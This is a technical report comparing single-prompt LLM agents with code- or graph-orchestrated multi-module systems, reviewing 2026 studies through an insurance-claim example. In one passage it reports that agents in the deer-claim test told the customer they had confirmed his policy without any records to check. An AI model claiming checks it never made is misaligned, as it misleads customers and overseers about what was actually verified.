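# Prompt-Based Agents and Multi-Module Systems: Consistency, Explainability and Maintenance Cost in Deployed LLM Applications

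## The two designs and the terms needed to compare them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. Companies build applications on LLMs to answer customers, process forms and write code. This report compares two designs for such applications. A prompt-based agent is a single LLM that has the whole procedure in its prompt and chooses its own next step. A multi-module system divides the work among several components, such as model calls, document searches, fixed rules and ordinary code, each with its own input and output. The choice of design affects how consistently the application behaves, how fully people can explain its decisions afterwards, and how much work it takes to keep the application correct once customers depend on it.

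### Model calls, contexts, tools and agents

Both designs consist of model calls, in which the application sends text to a model and receives text back. The text available to the model during a call is its context, which is measured in tokens, or pieces of words. The model retains nothing between calls, so an application that holds a conversation has to resend the earlier turns with every call.

Most contexts begin with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer writes and the customer normally never sees. In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) used the system prompt of a simulated insurance assistant to give the model the role of an experienced claims specialist, list its duties and ask it to be empathetic and transparent.

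On its own, a model can only write text. To look up a policy or send money, it needs tools, which are functions in ordinary software. The developer describes each tool's name, purpose and inputs in the context. To use a tool, the model replies with a structured request, called a tool call, that names the tool and fills in the inputs. The application runs the function, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. The model has no direct access to the database, so the application's code can always refuse a request.

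The word "agent" has no standard meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and compares two current definitions. OpenAI defines agents broadly as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's narrower definition requires that the model direct its own process and tool use. The narrower definition is more useful for comparing designs because it depends on what controls the process. Anthropic's 2024 guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, contrasts agents with workflows, in which models and tools follow paths that a programmer has set in code. An agent in this sense is just a model, some tools, and a loop that keeps calling the model with the latest result until the task ends or the loop hits a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

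### One insurance claim, handled two ways

Suppose an insurer wants software to handle claims on car policies. The procedure has four steps. Intake collects the policy number, what happened and what the damage will cost. The policy check looks up whether the policy was in force and what it includes. The coverage decision compares the accident with the policy's terms and exclusions. Finally, the insurer either pays or escalates the claim to a human adjuster, for instance when the terms are unclear or the sum is large. In one of Dennis and colleagues' test scenarios, a driver hits a deer on a country road at night, the repair estimate is $3,951, and the deductible (the part of the loss the policyholder bears) is $750. If the policy covers the accident, the insurer owes $3,201.

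A prompt-based agent gets all four steps in its system prompt, along with tools for looking up policies, making payments and calling in an adjuster. The driver writes that he hit a deer. The model asks for the policy number, requests a lookup, reads the result, decides that the policy covers the damage and requests a payment. Every call to the model contains the whole procedure, the whole conversation and every earlier tool result. If the driver mentions at the last moment that he was delivering parcels for pay, the model can go back and check for an exclusion, even if nobody planned for that case. It can also skip the policy check and pay straight away, because the order of the steps is set only by the prompt.

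In a multi-module system, at the other end, a program runs the procedure. It calls a model once to extract the policy number, date, cause and estimate from the driver's message into fields. Ordinary code fetches the policy. A second model call receives the fields and the policy terms and returns "covered", "not covered" or "unclear", with the clause it relied on. Code then subtracts the deductible and pays, or sends the file to an adjuster. The program cannot pay a claim that has not passed the policy check. But the coverage call receives only the fields, so if there is no field for paid delivery work, the system misses the exclusion. A handoff is the point where one module's output becomes the next module's input, and much of the disagreement over the two designs concerns the information lost there.

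### The designs in between

Where a system falls between these designs depends on what chooses the next step and what each model call can see. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes a workflow as implicit when it emerges from the agent's reasoning at run time, and as explicit when a practitioner has specified which component handles which input, in what order and under what conditions. The orchestrator is whatever decides which module runs next. It may be ordinary code or an additional model call. A model call made only to choose the next step is a routing call.

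| Design | Who chooses the next step | What each model call sees |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt holding everything | The model | The whole procedure and everything so far |
| A prompt assembled from text files | The model | The same, because all the files end up in one context |
| A procedure released one step at a time | A server outside the model | The current step and everything so far, but no later steps |
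| A pipeline run by code | A program, sometimes with routing calls | Whatever the program passes on |
| Several agents that message each other | The agents, or one model that directs the others | Its own instructions and the messages it receives |

The single-prompt design became practical for long procedures only recently. Dennis and colleagues wrote a prompt for an insurance-claims procedure with 55 steps in five phases. They numbered the steps, listed every branch at each decision point, and instructed the model to work out from the conversation which step it had reached. The procedure took about 4,000 tokens, which by their account was about the size of an entire context window in 2022 and would have left no room for the customer's messages. By 2025, leading models accepted 200,000 tokens or more, so the same text filled 2% of the window or less.

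When a prompt is assembled from text files, the software joins them into one context before the model reads them, so the prompt is modular only for the people who maintain it. The insurer might keep coverage rules in one file, payment limits in another and tone of voice in a third. *Instruction Bleed* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes four open-source systems built this way. One is OpenClaw, whose users combine files for personality, skills and general rules and can draw on more than 10,000 skill files from the community. Attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the others, runs across the entire text, so a heading between two files does not isolate them from each other. Such a prompt-composed agent therefore belongs with the single prompt on both questions.

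A system can also keep the model in one continuous session, where it sees its earlier steps, without letting it control their order. In *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026), a server gave the model one instruction and waited for a structured report before releasing the next. In the deer case, the model could not ask for a payment instruction before reporting on the policy check.

The simplest pipelines run by code use what Anthropic calls prompt chaining, where each model call works on the output of the previous one and the program can check the result in between. Others use routing, where a classifier sends glass damage down one path and injuries down another. Dennis and colleagues also ran their procedures through LangGraph, a popular framework in which a program gives the model the instructions for the current step and makes a routing call at each fork.

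At the far end of the range, several modules are themselves agents. An intake agent might pass the deer claim to a coverage agent, which could ask in reply whether the driver was working that night. Often one model directs the others. In the arrangement Anthropic calls orchestrator-workers, a central model breaks the task down, delegates the parts to other models and combines their results.

The term "multi-module" is broader than "multi-agent". The insurer's code-run pipeline, for example, has four modules (a database lookup, two model calls and a payment rule) but no agents. Researchers often call anything with several interacting components a "compound AI system", and *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) treats "multi-agent system" as a label that overlaps with "language-model pipeline" and "language-model program". *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues,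 2026) defines a single-agent system as one control loop under one model, and a multi-agent system as several model-backed agents that interact through structured protocols. In the paper's own hand-built "multi-agent" system for financial questions, however, a Python program dispatches the model calls and works out the final answer. Despite its label, this system has more in common with the insurer's pipeline than with a group of agents in conversation, so findings about systems like it may not apply to conversing agents, or vice versa.

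### An older version of the same choice

Builders of dialogue systems faced this decision well before today's models existed. *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020) describes the standard pipeline: one module to understand the user's words, one to track what the user wants so far, one to choose the system's next action (the policy) and one to generate the reply. Each needed its own design and often its own training data. To avoid that work, Wen, Vandyke and colleagues (2016), in *A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System*, built a restaurant-search assistant that they could train as a whole. Pipelines also have what *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) calls a credit assignment problem, because when only the whole system is scored, it is hard to tell which module is responsible for the result. Hosseini-Asl, McCann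 and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Language Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, then combined all four jobs in one model, SimpleTOD, trained starting from GPT-2, an early language model. On MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 conversations about restaurants, hotels, trains and the like, SimpleTOD's rate of answering everything the user asked for was 9.7 points higher than the best earlier result. The model still worked in steps. It wrote down what the user wanted, waited for a database search, wrote down its chosen actions and then wrote the reply, but it could use the whole conversation at each step. SimpleTOD learned this sequence from training examples, whereas a prompt-based agent reads its procedure as instructions.

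### Consistency, explainability and maintenance cost

Consistency covers at least three properties. The simplest is whether the same input gives the same outcome. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure this by running each task several times, computing (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and averaging the result over all tasks. The deer claim scores 1 if it comes out right in all ten of ten runs, 0.36 if it does in eight, and 0 if it does in five. A system that wrongly refuses the claim every time also scores 1, so the measure has to be used alongside accuracy.

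Two runs can arrive at the same payment through different steps. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of these steps separately from the outcome, because shifting sequences make compliance audits harder. They compare how often each action occurs and in what order. Schabert and Peters use a simpler measure called path consistency, which is the share of runs that follow the most common sequence of steps. They count only runs that used at least half of the prescribed tools.

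Consistency can also be measured within one conversation. Dennis and colleagues had a second model grade each conversation from 1 to 5, with 5 for an agent that never contradicted itself or repeated a question. An agent could score 5 in every conversation and still give two drivers with the same deer claim different decisions, so two studies of "consistency" may have measured unrelated things.

Explainability also covers separate questions: which steps ran, which rule applied, and why the model wrote what it wrote. Most people use "explainability" for all of these, but NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the US standards institute's 2023 risk-management framework, makes a similar division with separate names. It uses "transparency" for what happened, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it did and what the decision means to the user.

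For the deer claim, the insurer can check which steps ran if the application keeps a trace, the recorded sequence of model calls, tool calls and results in one run. The final answer alone isn't enough, because if the driver had mentioned his deductible, an agent could arrive at $3,201 without opening the policy, and the letter to the customer would look the same. The insurer can tell which rule applied by reading the program if the rule is in code, but if a model judged the coverage, it has only the clause that the model cited. In either design, the hardest question to answer is why the model wrote what it did. A model will give a reason on request, but that reason is more generated text, and the trace cannot show whether it played any part in the decision.

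Maintenance cost is the cost of keeping the system correct after release. For ordinary software, IEEE's reference page *Software maintenance* puts it at 60 to 80 percent of total cost over a system's life. The standard classification has four kinds of maintenance. Corrective work fixes faults, such as an intake step that misreads dates. Adaptive work responds to changes outside the system. Perfective work improves the system, for example by adding support for windscreen claims. Preventive work removes weaknesses before they cause a failure.

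Language models make each of these less predictable. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers, point out that a change to a prompt, model or interface can disrupt behaviour the team had already accepted. Adaptive work also includes model migration, which means moving a working application from one model version to another. The supplier's release schedule often forces this move. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, identify a further running cost, the stochastic tax, which covers the testing, monitoring, retries and human escalations that a team pays for because the same input can produce different behaviour.

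Both designs can become hard to maintain. Hydari and colleagues describe prompts to which teams keep adding small rules ("do not promise refunds", "respond in JSON") until nobody can edit them safely. They also describe a real insurance workflow in which specialised agents for car, home and life policies ran one after another. Each agent added delay, each handoff could fail, and a change to one step could require retesting the whole chain.

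## Who decides the next step: the model or a program

After each message from the driver, either the model or a program has to decide what the insurer's software does next. Suppose the driver has already given his policy number and described the accident, and now writes that the garage wants $3,951 for the bumper, the bonnet and a headlight. The software should ask for anything still missing from the file, move the claim on to the coverage decision if the file is complete, or end the conversation if the driver wants to drop the claim.

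### One message, handled three ways

A prompt-based agent handles a message in one model call, in which the model works out from the conversation which step it has reached, chooses an exit from that step and writes the reply. The prompts by Dennis and colleagues tell the model to leave step numbers out of the reply, so the insurer can only infer from the wording which exit the model took.

In a graph orchestrator, a program keeps track of the current step. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developer defines a state, which is a record with named fields that every step can read and update. Nodes are small functions that each do one job, such as looking up a document or drafting a reply. The edges between them are either plain or conditional. A plain edge always leads to the same node, while a conditional edge runs a short routing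 function that reads the state and returns a label, and the program goes to the node with that label.

In Dennis and colleagues' LangGraph system, the state holds the conversation and the name of the current node. When the driver's message arrives, the program adds that node's instructions to the system prompt and the model writes a reply. Because this node has several exits, the program also makes a routing call. It gives the model the conversation and the list of exits, and the model returns one label, such as "missing documents". The program then moves to the matching node.

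A program can also choose the next step without calling a model, as in the insurer's code-run pipeline. After a model call has turned the driver's message into fields, code checks them against a list of what a collision claim requires. If a required field is empty, the program calls the model again, only to write a polite question about it. Otherwise, the program starts the coverage step.

LangGraph supports both kinds of routing. The routing functions that Pearson and colleagues recommend are a few lines of ordinary code. In one of their examples, a model writes a database query and a validation step checks it. If the error field is empty, the program runs the query. If there is an error and attempts remain, it sends the query and the error message back to the model. If no attempts remain, it gives up. In another example, a high risk score makes the program stop, save the state and show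 the draft to a human reviewer, then resume from the same point when the reviewer answers. Pearson and colleagues recommend a graph when a process has to pause and resume, when failures need a repair route, or when someone will later ask which branch ran. They advise against one for a short task with no branches, and they don't expect a graph to improve what the model writes.

If a model assigned the risk score, though, the branch still depends on a sampled judgment made one step earlier. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, calls LangGraph's routing semi-deterministic because the graph limits where a run can go next, but the model's output at run time often picks among the permitted exits. Of the 70 open-source agent projects that Wei surveyed, 42 have no such limits and let a model choose each next step in a loop.

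### The comparison by Dennis and colleagues

In April 2026, Dennis and colleagues compared the single prompt with the LangGraph system that makes routing calls, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent in both. They wrote three procedures: travel booking and Zoom technical support, with 14 nodes each, and the 55-node insurance claim. They ran 200 conversations per design on each procedure, 1,200 in all. Claude Sonnet also played the customer. It was given a sheet describing the customer's circumstances and temperament, but could not see the flowchart.

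A Claude Sonnet judge then graded every conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without being told which design had produced it. Task success meant bringing the procedure to a clear end, and information accuracy meant correctly using what the customer had said. The other three criteria were consistency, the handling of changes and ambiguity, and how natural the conversation sounded. The table lists the single prompt's figure first and LangGraph's second.

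| Prompt / LangGraph | Travel (14 nodes) | Zoom support (14 nodes) | Insurance (55 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 4.53 / 4.17 | 4.92 / 4.62 | 4.78 / 4.42 |
| Information accuracy | 4.64 / 4.21 | 4.92 / 4.75 | 4.79 / 4.45 |
| Consistency | 4.96 / 4.32 | 4.99 / 4.55 | 4.83 / 4.39 |
| Graceful handling | 4.96 / 4.62 | 5.00 / 4.52 | 4.96 / 4.38 |
| Naturalness | 5.00 / 4.84 | 5.00 / 4.64 | 5.00 / 4.58 |
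| Failed conversations | 11.5% / 24% | 0.5% / 9% | 5% / 17% |
| Model calls per conversation | 8.7 / 10.8 | 6.9 / 9.4 | 10.0 / 17.3 |
| Tokens per conversation | 27,687 / 17,645 | 21,429 / 12,517 | 68,132 / 42,876 |
| Cost per conversation | $0.103 / $0.077 | $0.076 / $0.054 | $0.223 / $0.174 |

The single prompt scored higher in all 15 quality comparisons, all statistically significant. It also failed less often, with failure defined as a task success grade of 3 or lower for a conversation. On Zoom support, it failed once in 200 conversations, while LangGraph failed 18 times. LangGraph needed more model calls, partly for routing and partly because some of its conversations ran longer (26.4 turns versus 19.0 in insurance). The single prompt used more tokens because every call includes the whole procedure, and it cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much as LangGraph.

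The team found that some of the failed LangGraph conversations ended before the customer had what they needed, and others kept repeating the same steps. In insurance, a wrong label at one of the six branching points could cause errors in every later step. If the router misread the type of claim at intake, the agent asked the wrong questions and then judged coverage on the wrong basis. In the failed deer claim, the orchestrator sent the conversation to a coverage node, which asked again for things the driver had already said, and the claim never reached settlement. The judge gave this conversation 2 for task success and gave the single prompt 5 on the same scenario.

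Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap to fragmentation: the orchestrated model works from one node's instructions and loses track of the conversation as a whole. They also list errors that only an orchestrator can make. The router can misread the conversation and fall back on a default exit, two exits can both seem to fit, and a node's instructions can conflict with what the customer has just said. Their prompts suggest a further cause. The instructions at a fork already tell the model to check whether information is missing and reply accordingly, and the routing call then asks the model to make the same check again. When the two answers differ, the customer gets a reply suited to one branch while the program moves to another.

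### Judges, customers and prices

A Claude judge may prefer text that Claude wrote freely, so Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade all 1,200 conversations again with the same instructions. Eleven of the 15 comparisons still significantly favoured the single prompt, and none favoured LangGraph. The single prompt's lead on consistency in insurance grew from 0.43 to 0.58, but its lead on task success there fell from 0.36 to 0.17, and the naturalness gap nearly disappeared, with both designs close to 4.0. The Claude judge had given all single-prompt conversations in travel and Zoom support a 5 for naturalness, although its instructions said that a 5 should be rare. The failure rates in the table come from the Claude judge's grades, so they probably overstate the difference somewhat.

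A bigger problem is that task success records only whether the conversation reached a clear end. Nobody checked whether the insurer should have paid, or how much, and the agents had no tools to look anything up. In the deer conversations, both agents told the driver they had confirmed his Premium policy, although they had no policy records to check. The simulated customer then wrongly corrected the single-prompt agent for calling it a Standard policy, and the agent apologised. The judge still gave that conversation full marks for task success. If the agent had had access to a policy database, claiming to have confirmed the policy without looking it up would have meant skipping a policy check.

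Some of the evidence for fragmentation is also thin. In a travel example, the orchestrated agent took a budget of €2,600 as the total for four people, and the customer then explained that it was per person. Dennis and colleagues blame the orchestrator for losing this information between nodes, but the customer had not given it before the correction. The customer was just as ambiguous with the single-prompt agent, but the ambiguity happened not to matter in that conversation.

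More important for the choice between the two designs, the orchestrator never decided a branch itself. Claude chose the exit in both conditions, reading the whole procedure in one and a short list of labels in the other. It routed better when it could see the whole procedure, at least on procedures of up to about 4,000 tokens. The experiment did not test a program that picks the branch by comparing fields, even though the paper's title declares agent orchestration obsolete for procedural tasks. Dennis and colleagues are more careful in their limitations, where they say that orchestration may still help with smaller models, with steps that need different models, and with tools that act on outside systems, which almost any real insurance claim involves.

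The cost comparison, however, probably favors LangGraph. It uses list prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, without the discount that suppliers give for repeated text. Anthropic charges about a tenth of the list price for recently cached input, after a 25% surcharge the first time. In the insurance conversations, ten calls each repeated the same 4,000 tokens of procedure, which accounted for about $0.12 of the $0.223. With caching, that part would cost under $0.03 and the whole conversation about $0.13, less than LangGraph's $0.174. LangGraph would save much less, because a cache covers only text that is unchanged from the beginning, and this orchestrator changes the system prompt from node to node. Caches also expire after a few minutes, so the saving would be smaller if a customer paused to find paperwork.

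As of early December 2026 there seems to be no published replication of the experiment and no direct reply to it.

### The same model on a much longer procedure

The best evidence against the single prompt is slightly older. *Arbor* (Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues, February 2026) tested the two designs on a physical therapy triage procedure with 449 nodes. Written out, the procedure takes about 120,000 tokens, some thirty times the length of the insurance procedure. The team works at Sword Health, a company that uses such a procedure with patients. They took 20 real written conversations between clinicians and patients, 174 turns in all, and marked by hand which node each patient message should lead to. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the right node on 43.3% of turns with the whole tree in its prompt, and on 91.1% with the team's LangGraph system.

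This orchestrator also routes by model call, so a weakness in model routing itself can't explain Dennis and colleagues' results. The two orchestrators differ in detail. In Arbor, the routing call gets only the current node's exits, about two on average, along with the recent conversation and known facts about the patient. The model reasons before it chooses, and it can choose to stay at the current node. If it moves, the program immediately makes the routing call again from the new node, so the conversation can skip questions the patient has already answered. A separate call then writes the message, and its context includes the reasoning behind the routing decision. These features are aimed at the kinds of faults that made the deer claim fail, namely repeated questions and a reply that didn't match the branch.

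The single prompt's accuracy depended on the model. GPT-5 reached 82.8% at its highest reasoning setting and 62.8% at its lowest, while Gemini 3 Flash reached 83.9% and the small open model Qwen3 30B only 14.9%. With the orchestrator, Silva and colleagues found that all the proprietary models reached around 90%. Averaged over ten models, the orchestrator was 88.2% accurate and cost $0.012 per turn, compared with 58.8% and $0.166 for the single prompt. The cost figures come from public prices and total token counts, so caching would probably narrow the cost gap. The orchestrator was faster on average, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 17.8 seconds per turn with it and 9.1 without. Where both designs picked the correct node, three physical therapists rated their messages about equally good.

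Because the test used recorded conversations, an early mistake couldn't affect later turns. This made scoring clean but hid the loops and knock-on errors that accounted for many of LangGraph's failures in the simulated conversations. At 91% accuracy per turn and an average of 8.7 turns, only about 44% of conversations would follow the marked path to the end if errors were independent. The scoring was strict, though, since a clarifying question counted as an error wherever the marked path moved on.

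The two experiments suggest that whether a model can follow a procedure from a single prompt depends a lot on the procedure's length and the model's reasoning ability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could keep its place in 4,000 tokens of procedure but not in 120,000. Both experiments used models from 2025, so the length at which a single prompt breaks down has probably risen since, though neither experiment measured that length.

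### The case for putting control in code

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, object to both arrangements on principle. Their example is fetching and summarising eight web pages, which a three-line loop can do. A model in charge of the same job samples each next action from a probability distribution, so it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. If each choice is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, all *n* choices are right with probability *pⁿ*. For 20 choices, that is 82% at 99% per choice, and 98% with a better model at 99.9%. Qi and colleagues argue that better prompts and models improve *p*, but only a written loop guarantees eight iterations.

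They are plainly right about the loop. It is less clear how much this supports the deer claim, because the formula assumes that errors are never corrected. A model with the whole conversation in its context can go back and ask a question it skipped. In the experiment by Dennis and colleagues, the single prompt failed on 5% of conversations with the 55-node procedure and 11.5% with the 14-node travel procedure. If errors simply accumulated with length, we would expect the longer procedure to fail more often.

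A program takes a branch if and only if its condition holds, but in a claims system the condition often depends on a model's output. If the extraction call misses that the driver was delivering parcels for pay, the code will follow the wrong branch. Qi and colleagues even let the program call the model to choose the next stage, which is effectively a routing call. The code still guarantees that the next stage is a permitted one, that every prescribed check runs, and that loops end.

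As evidence, Qi and colleagues report results on OSWorld, a set of tasks for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its own, with up to 100 steps, completed 78.5% of the browser tasks and 60.2% of those that span several applications. When a program ran the loop, the same model completed 93.5% and 80.0% in at most 15 steps. Their agent scored 86.8% overall, against 80.4% for the strongest rival, but those scores are probably not comparable. The agent targets three categories of task, and the rivals' overall scores seem to cover more, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats another model in all three and still has the lower total. The category results can't show that having a program run the loop caused the improvement, because nobody tested the same agent with the model in control of the loop.

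### Rules in code against rules in the prompt

Qiu, Ye and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba, tried to isolate the effect in *Blueprint First, Model Second*. In their system, an expert writes the procedure as a program that calls the model only for bounded jobs, such as choosing a restaurant from a list the code has already filtered. They tested it on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a trip plan passes only if it meets both the traveller's stated requirements, such as the budget, and common-sense ones, such as ending in the home city. With Claude Sonnet 4, the program passed on 35.56% of requests. ATLAS, a Google system whose agents coordinate through prompts, passed on 18.00%, and a plain agent loop on 10.40%.

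To test whether the program's advantage came from having the benchmark's rules built in, Qiu and colleagues wrote the same rules into its rivals' prompts and ran 100 of the requests. ATLAS scored 24.5 and the program 37.2. The researchers conclude that stating a rule in a prompt doesn't prevent a model from breaking it.

The idea is sound, but the reported numbers have problems. The program's pass rates of 35.56% overall, 54.44% on common-sense requirements and 38.89% on stated requirements reportedly come from 1,000 requests, but no whole number of passes out of 1,000, or out of 3,000 for three runs, gives any of these rates. All three match whole numbers of passes out of 180 (64, 98 and 70), which is the size of the benchmark's separate validation set. If the program ran on that set and ATLAS on the 1,000 requests, the headline comparison is between results on different questions. The program's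 score of 37.2 on the follow-up test is also inconsistent with the main results. Qiu and colleagues define that score as the average share of requirements met, which should be about 71 based on their main results. It seems reasonable to believe that the program did better, but not to rely on the size of its lead.

The plain agent loop repeated a restaurant 156 times and ATLAS 20 times. The program never did, because it kept a list of restaurants already used and removed them from the choices. But when the ATLAS developers added an explicit hint about repeats to their prompts, the 20 fell to 2. Two errors would be acceptable in many applications, though for an insurer paying claims it depends on what an error costs. A program also enforces only the rules its developers include, and this one broke more of the travellers' stated requirements than ATLAS did, 336 against 265. Qiu and colleagues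 attribute this to having concentrated their checks on the unstated requirements.

They also describe two systems in daily use. One diagnoses servers that run out of memory, partly by taking a full copy of the memory, which briefly freezes the machine. Engineers are supposed to take the machine out of service first, but that step was skipped about six times a quarter. The team then added a check that blocks the copy until the machine is out of service, and the number fell to zero. This is a before-and-after count at one company, but it's hard to see what else could have stopped the incidents so completely.

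*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, January 2026) comes closest to directly testing the effect of letting code choose the branches in customer service, though it used older models. It gave GPT-4o either the whole procedure in a single prompt or one node at a time, with code choosing the next node from tool results. When everything worked, the two designs followed the procedure equally well, scoring 0.871 with the single prompt and 0.873 with code, out of 1. When a tool failed, the single-prompt score dropped to 0.511 because the model often continued anyway, while the score with code stayed at 0.857.

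### Where the two sides agree and where they conflict

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both limit their claims to tasks with a known procedure, and both regard routing by the model as a weak point. Dennis and colleagues found that it produced errors, and Qi and colleagues predicted that it would. So the finding that a single prompt beats an orchestrator with model-made routing doesn't count against code-controlled flow, and supporters of code-controlled flow could cite it. Both sides also keep the model for what it does well, which is understanding the driver's messages and giving decent replies.

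The two sides disagree about what better models will change. Dennis and colleagues suggest that models may have outgrown the scaffolding, and the single-prompt results in Arbor, which rise steeply with more reasoning, give that some support. Qi and colleagues respond that a stronger model only makes errors rarer. Both can be true. A rare error matters little if it is a repeated question, but much more if it is a payment on a lapsed policy. The two sides also give opposite advice about open-ended work such as research. Dennis and colleagues think frameworks may help there, while Qi and colleagues, like Qiu and colleagues, would leave it to a model-driven agent.

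Nobody has yet settled the central question by testing a current model with real tools on the insurance procedure, once in a single prompt and once with code choosing every branch it can. Some of the disagreement may be resolvable without that experiment. The memory-copy check works because it sits in front of a dangerous action, and it would work just as well if a model were choosing the steps. An insurer with a prompt-based agent could build the same check into the payment tool, so that the tool rejects any claim without a recorded policy check. That would secure the guarantee Qi and colleagues care about at the point where it matters most, while the model keeps access to the whole conversation. The check can block a wrong payment, but it can't make the agent ask whether the driver was working that night.

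## What is lost and gained when work passes between modules

In the insurer's code-run pipeline, the fact that the driver delivers parcels is lost at the first handoff if the form has no field for it. But the coverage module gets a few hundred tokens of relevant text, while a prompt-based agent has to find the same facts in a long conversation. Several teams measured these two effects in 2026 and reached opposite conclusions about which design works better. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how long their tasks were and what their handoffs left out.

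### Why a message can't hold more than its source

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, April 2026) gives a short proof to support the argument for keeping everything in one context. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context of a single agent, and *M* the message that one module passes to the next. The first module writes *M* from *C*, so *M* holds no information about *Y* that *C* lacks.

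Suppose the second module uses some rule to get from *M* to an answer. A single agent with *C* can write *M* itself, apply the same rule, and be right exactly as often. It may also do better, because it can use parts of *C* that *M* omits. So the lowest error rate achievable from *C* is never higher than the lowest achievable from *M*. The general result is the data processing inequality, *I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M)*, where *I* measures how much information one variable gives about another.

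The proof assumes the best possible use of both *C* and *M*, an assumption Tran and Kiela call perfect context utilization. A real model may fall well short of this on a long text. The proof also assumes that *M* comes only from *C*. A module that looks up the policy adds new information, although a single agent with the same tool could add it too.

Tran and Kiela then tested the idea on FRAMES and MuSiQue, two sets of questions that require combining several facts. They gave every design the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning, because earlier comparisons had often let the multi-agent system do more reasoning in total. Their main multi-agent design was a sequential pipeline, in which a planner splits the question into steps, a worker handles each step and passes a message on, and a last call writes the answer. They also tried four others, including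 a debate in which two agents answer separately and then criticise each other. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

With a cap of 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% across models and datasets, the pipeline 37.9% and debate 38.8%. With 10,000, the figures were 42.6%, 38.7% and 42.0%. The single agent's lead over the pipeline is fairly stable at about four points, but its lead over debate nearly disappears as the budget grows. It fell behind on average only at 100 tokens, which is too few for any real reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, did better with debate on MuSiQue, by three to five points at every cap from 500 tokens up, so the paper's title claims somewhat more than its results support. The debaters start from the whole question, so a debate loses less at its handoffs than a chain of workers does.

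The cap only set an upper limit on thinking, and the pipeline used more of its allowance. On MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as many thinking tokens in the pipeline as it did alone. Even so, the model alone correctly answered 124 questions that the pipeline got wrong, while the pipeline correctly answered 72 that the model alone got wrong. In 23 of the 124, the right answer appeared in the pipeline's reasoning but not in its final answer.

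Tran and Kiela also corrupted the context to see when the pipeline would overtake the single agent, using Qwen3-30B on MuSiQue with 1,000 thinking tokens. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead. At 70%, the pipeline was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect. But when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is probably their closest test to a long customer conversation, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. Few real applications have contexts made up mostly of random words, so the random-token test shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it's common.

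### Measuring the loss at one handoff

A pipeline and a single agent differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show how much of the accuracy gap comes from the handoffs. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, September 2026) isolates that part using pipelines of three or four model calls for mathematics problems. In the main pipeline, the first call lists the quantities and the question, a later call sets up the arithmetic, and the last gives the answer. In the strict version, every call after the first receives only the previous call's output, while in the other version it also receives the original problem. Both versions use the same model, prompts, number of calls and output length limit. The decomposition tax is the accuracy of the version with the original problem minus that of the strict version.

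The largest tax in the main results was 40.5 points, for Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google. It solved 15.0% of 200 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark in the strict pipeline and 55.5% when every call included the problem. The team tested 21 open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. On the four-call pipeline, the tax was clearly above zero for 17 of 20 models on MATH-500 and for 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard, a set of school word problems that other researchers had made harder.

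To test whether repeating the problem helps only because it lengthens the prompt, Bu and colleagues ran a placebo on GSM-Hard in which they replaced all but at most one of the repeated problem's words with underscores. The placebo added at least 60% of the extra tokens that full repetition adds, but accuracy fell by half a point to a point on all three models they tried. Restoring half the words recovered almost nothing. A later call seems to need nearly the whole problem for the repetition to help.

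The first call's instructions heavily affect what it leaves out. In a three-call pipeline on MATH-500, the tax was 36.5 points when Bu and colleagues told Gemma-3-12B to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". It fell to 7.0 when they also told it to include "every relationship stated between them". The extra clause lowered the tax for all nine models they tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard.

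The same thing could happen to the deer claim if the garage's $3,951 included $400 for a headlight that was cracked before the accident. An intake module that lists quantities would pass on 3,951 and 400, and the coverage module couldn't determine whether to subtract the 400, add it or ignore it.

Letting the first call write prose instead of a list also helped. With the clause about relationships left out, this change cut Gemma-3-12B's accuracy loss from 36.5 points to 11.5. Some of these results may depend on the prompts' wording, though. When the team removed the mathematical vocabulary from the three-call prompts, most of the loss on MATH-500 disappeared, while the four-call pipeline lost as much as before.

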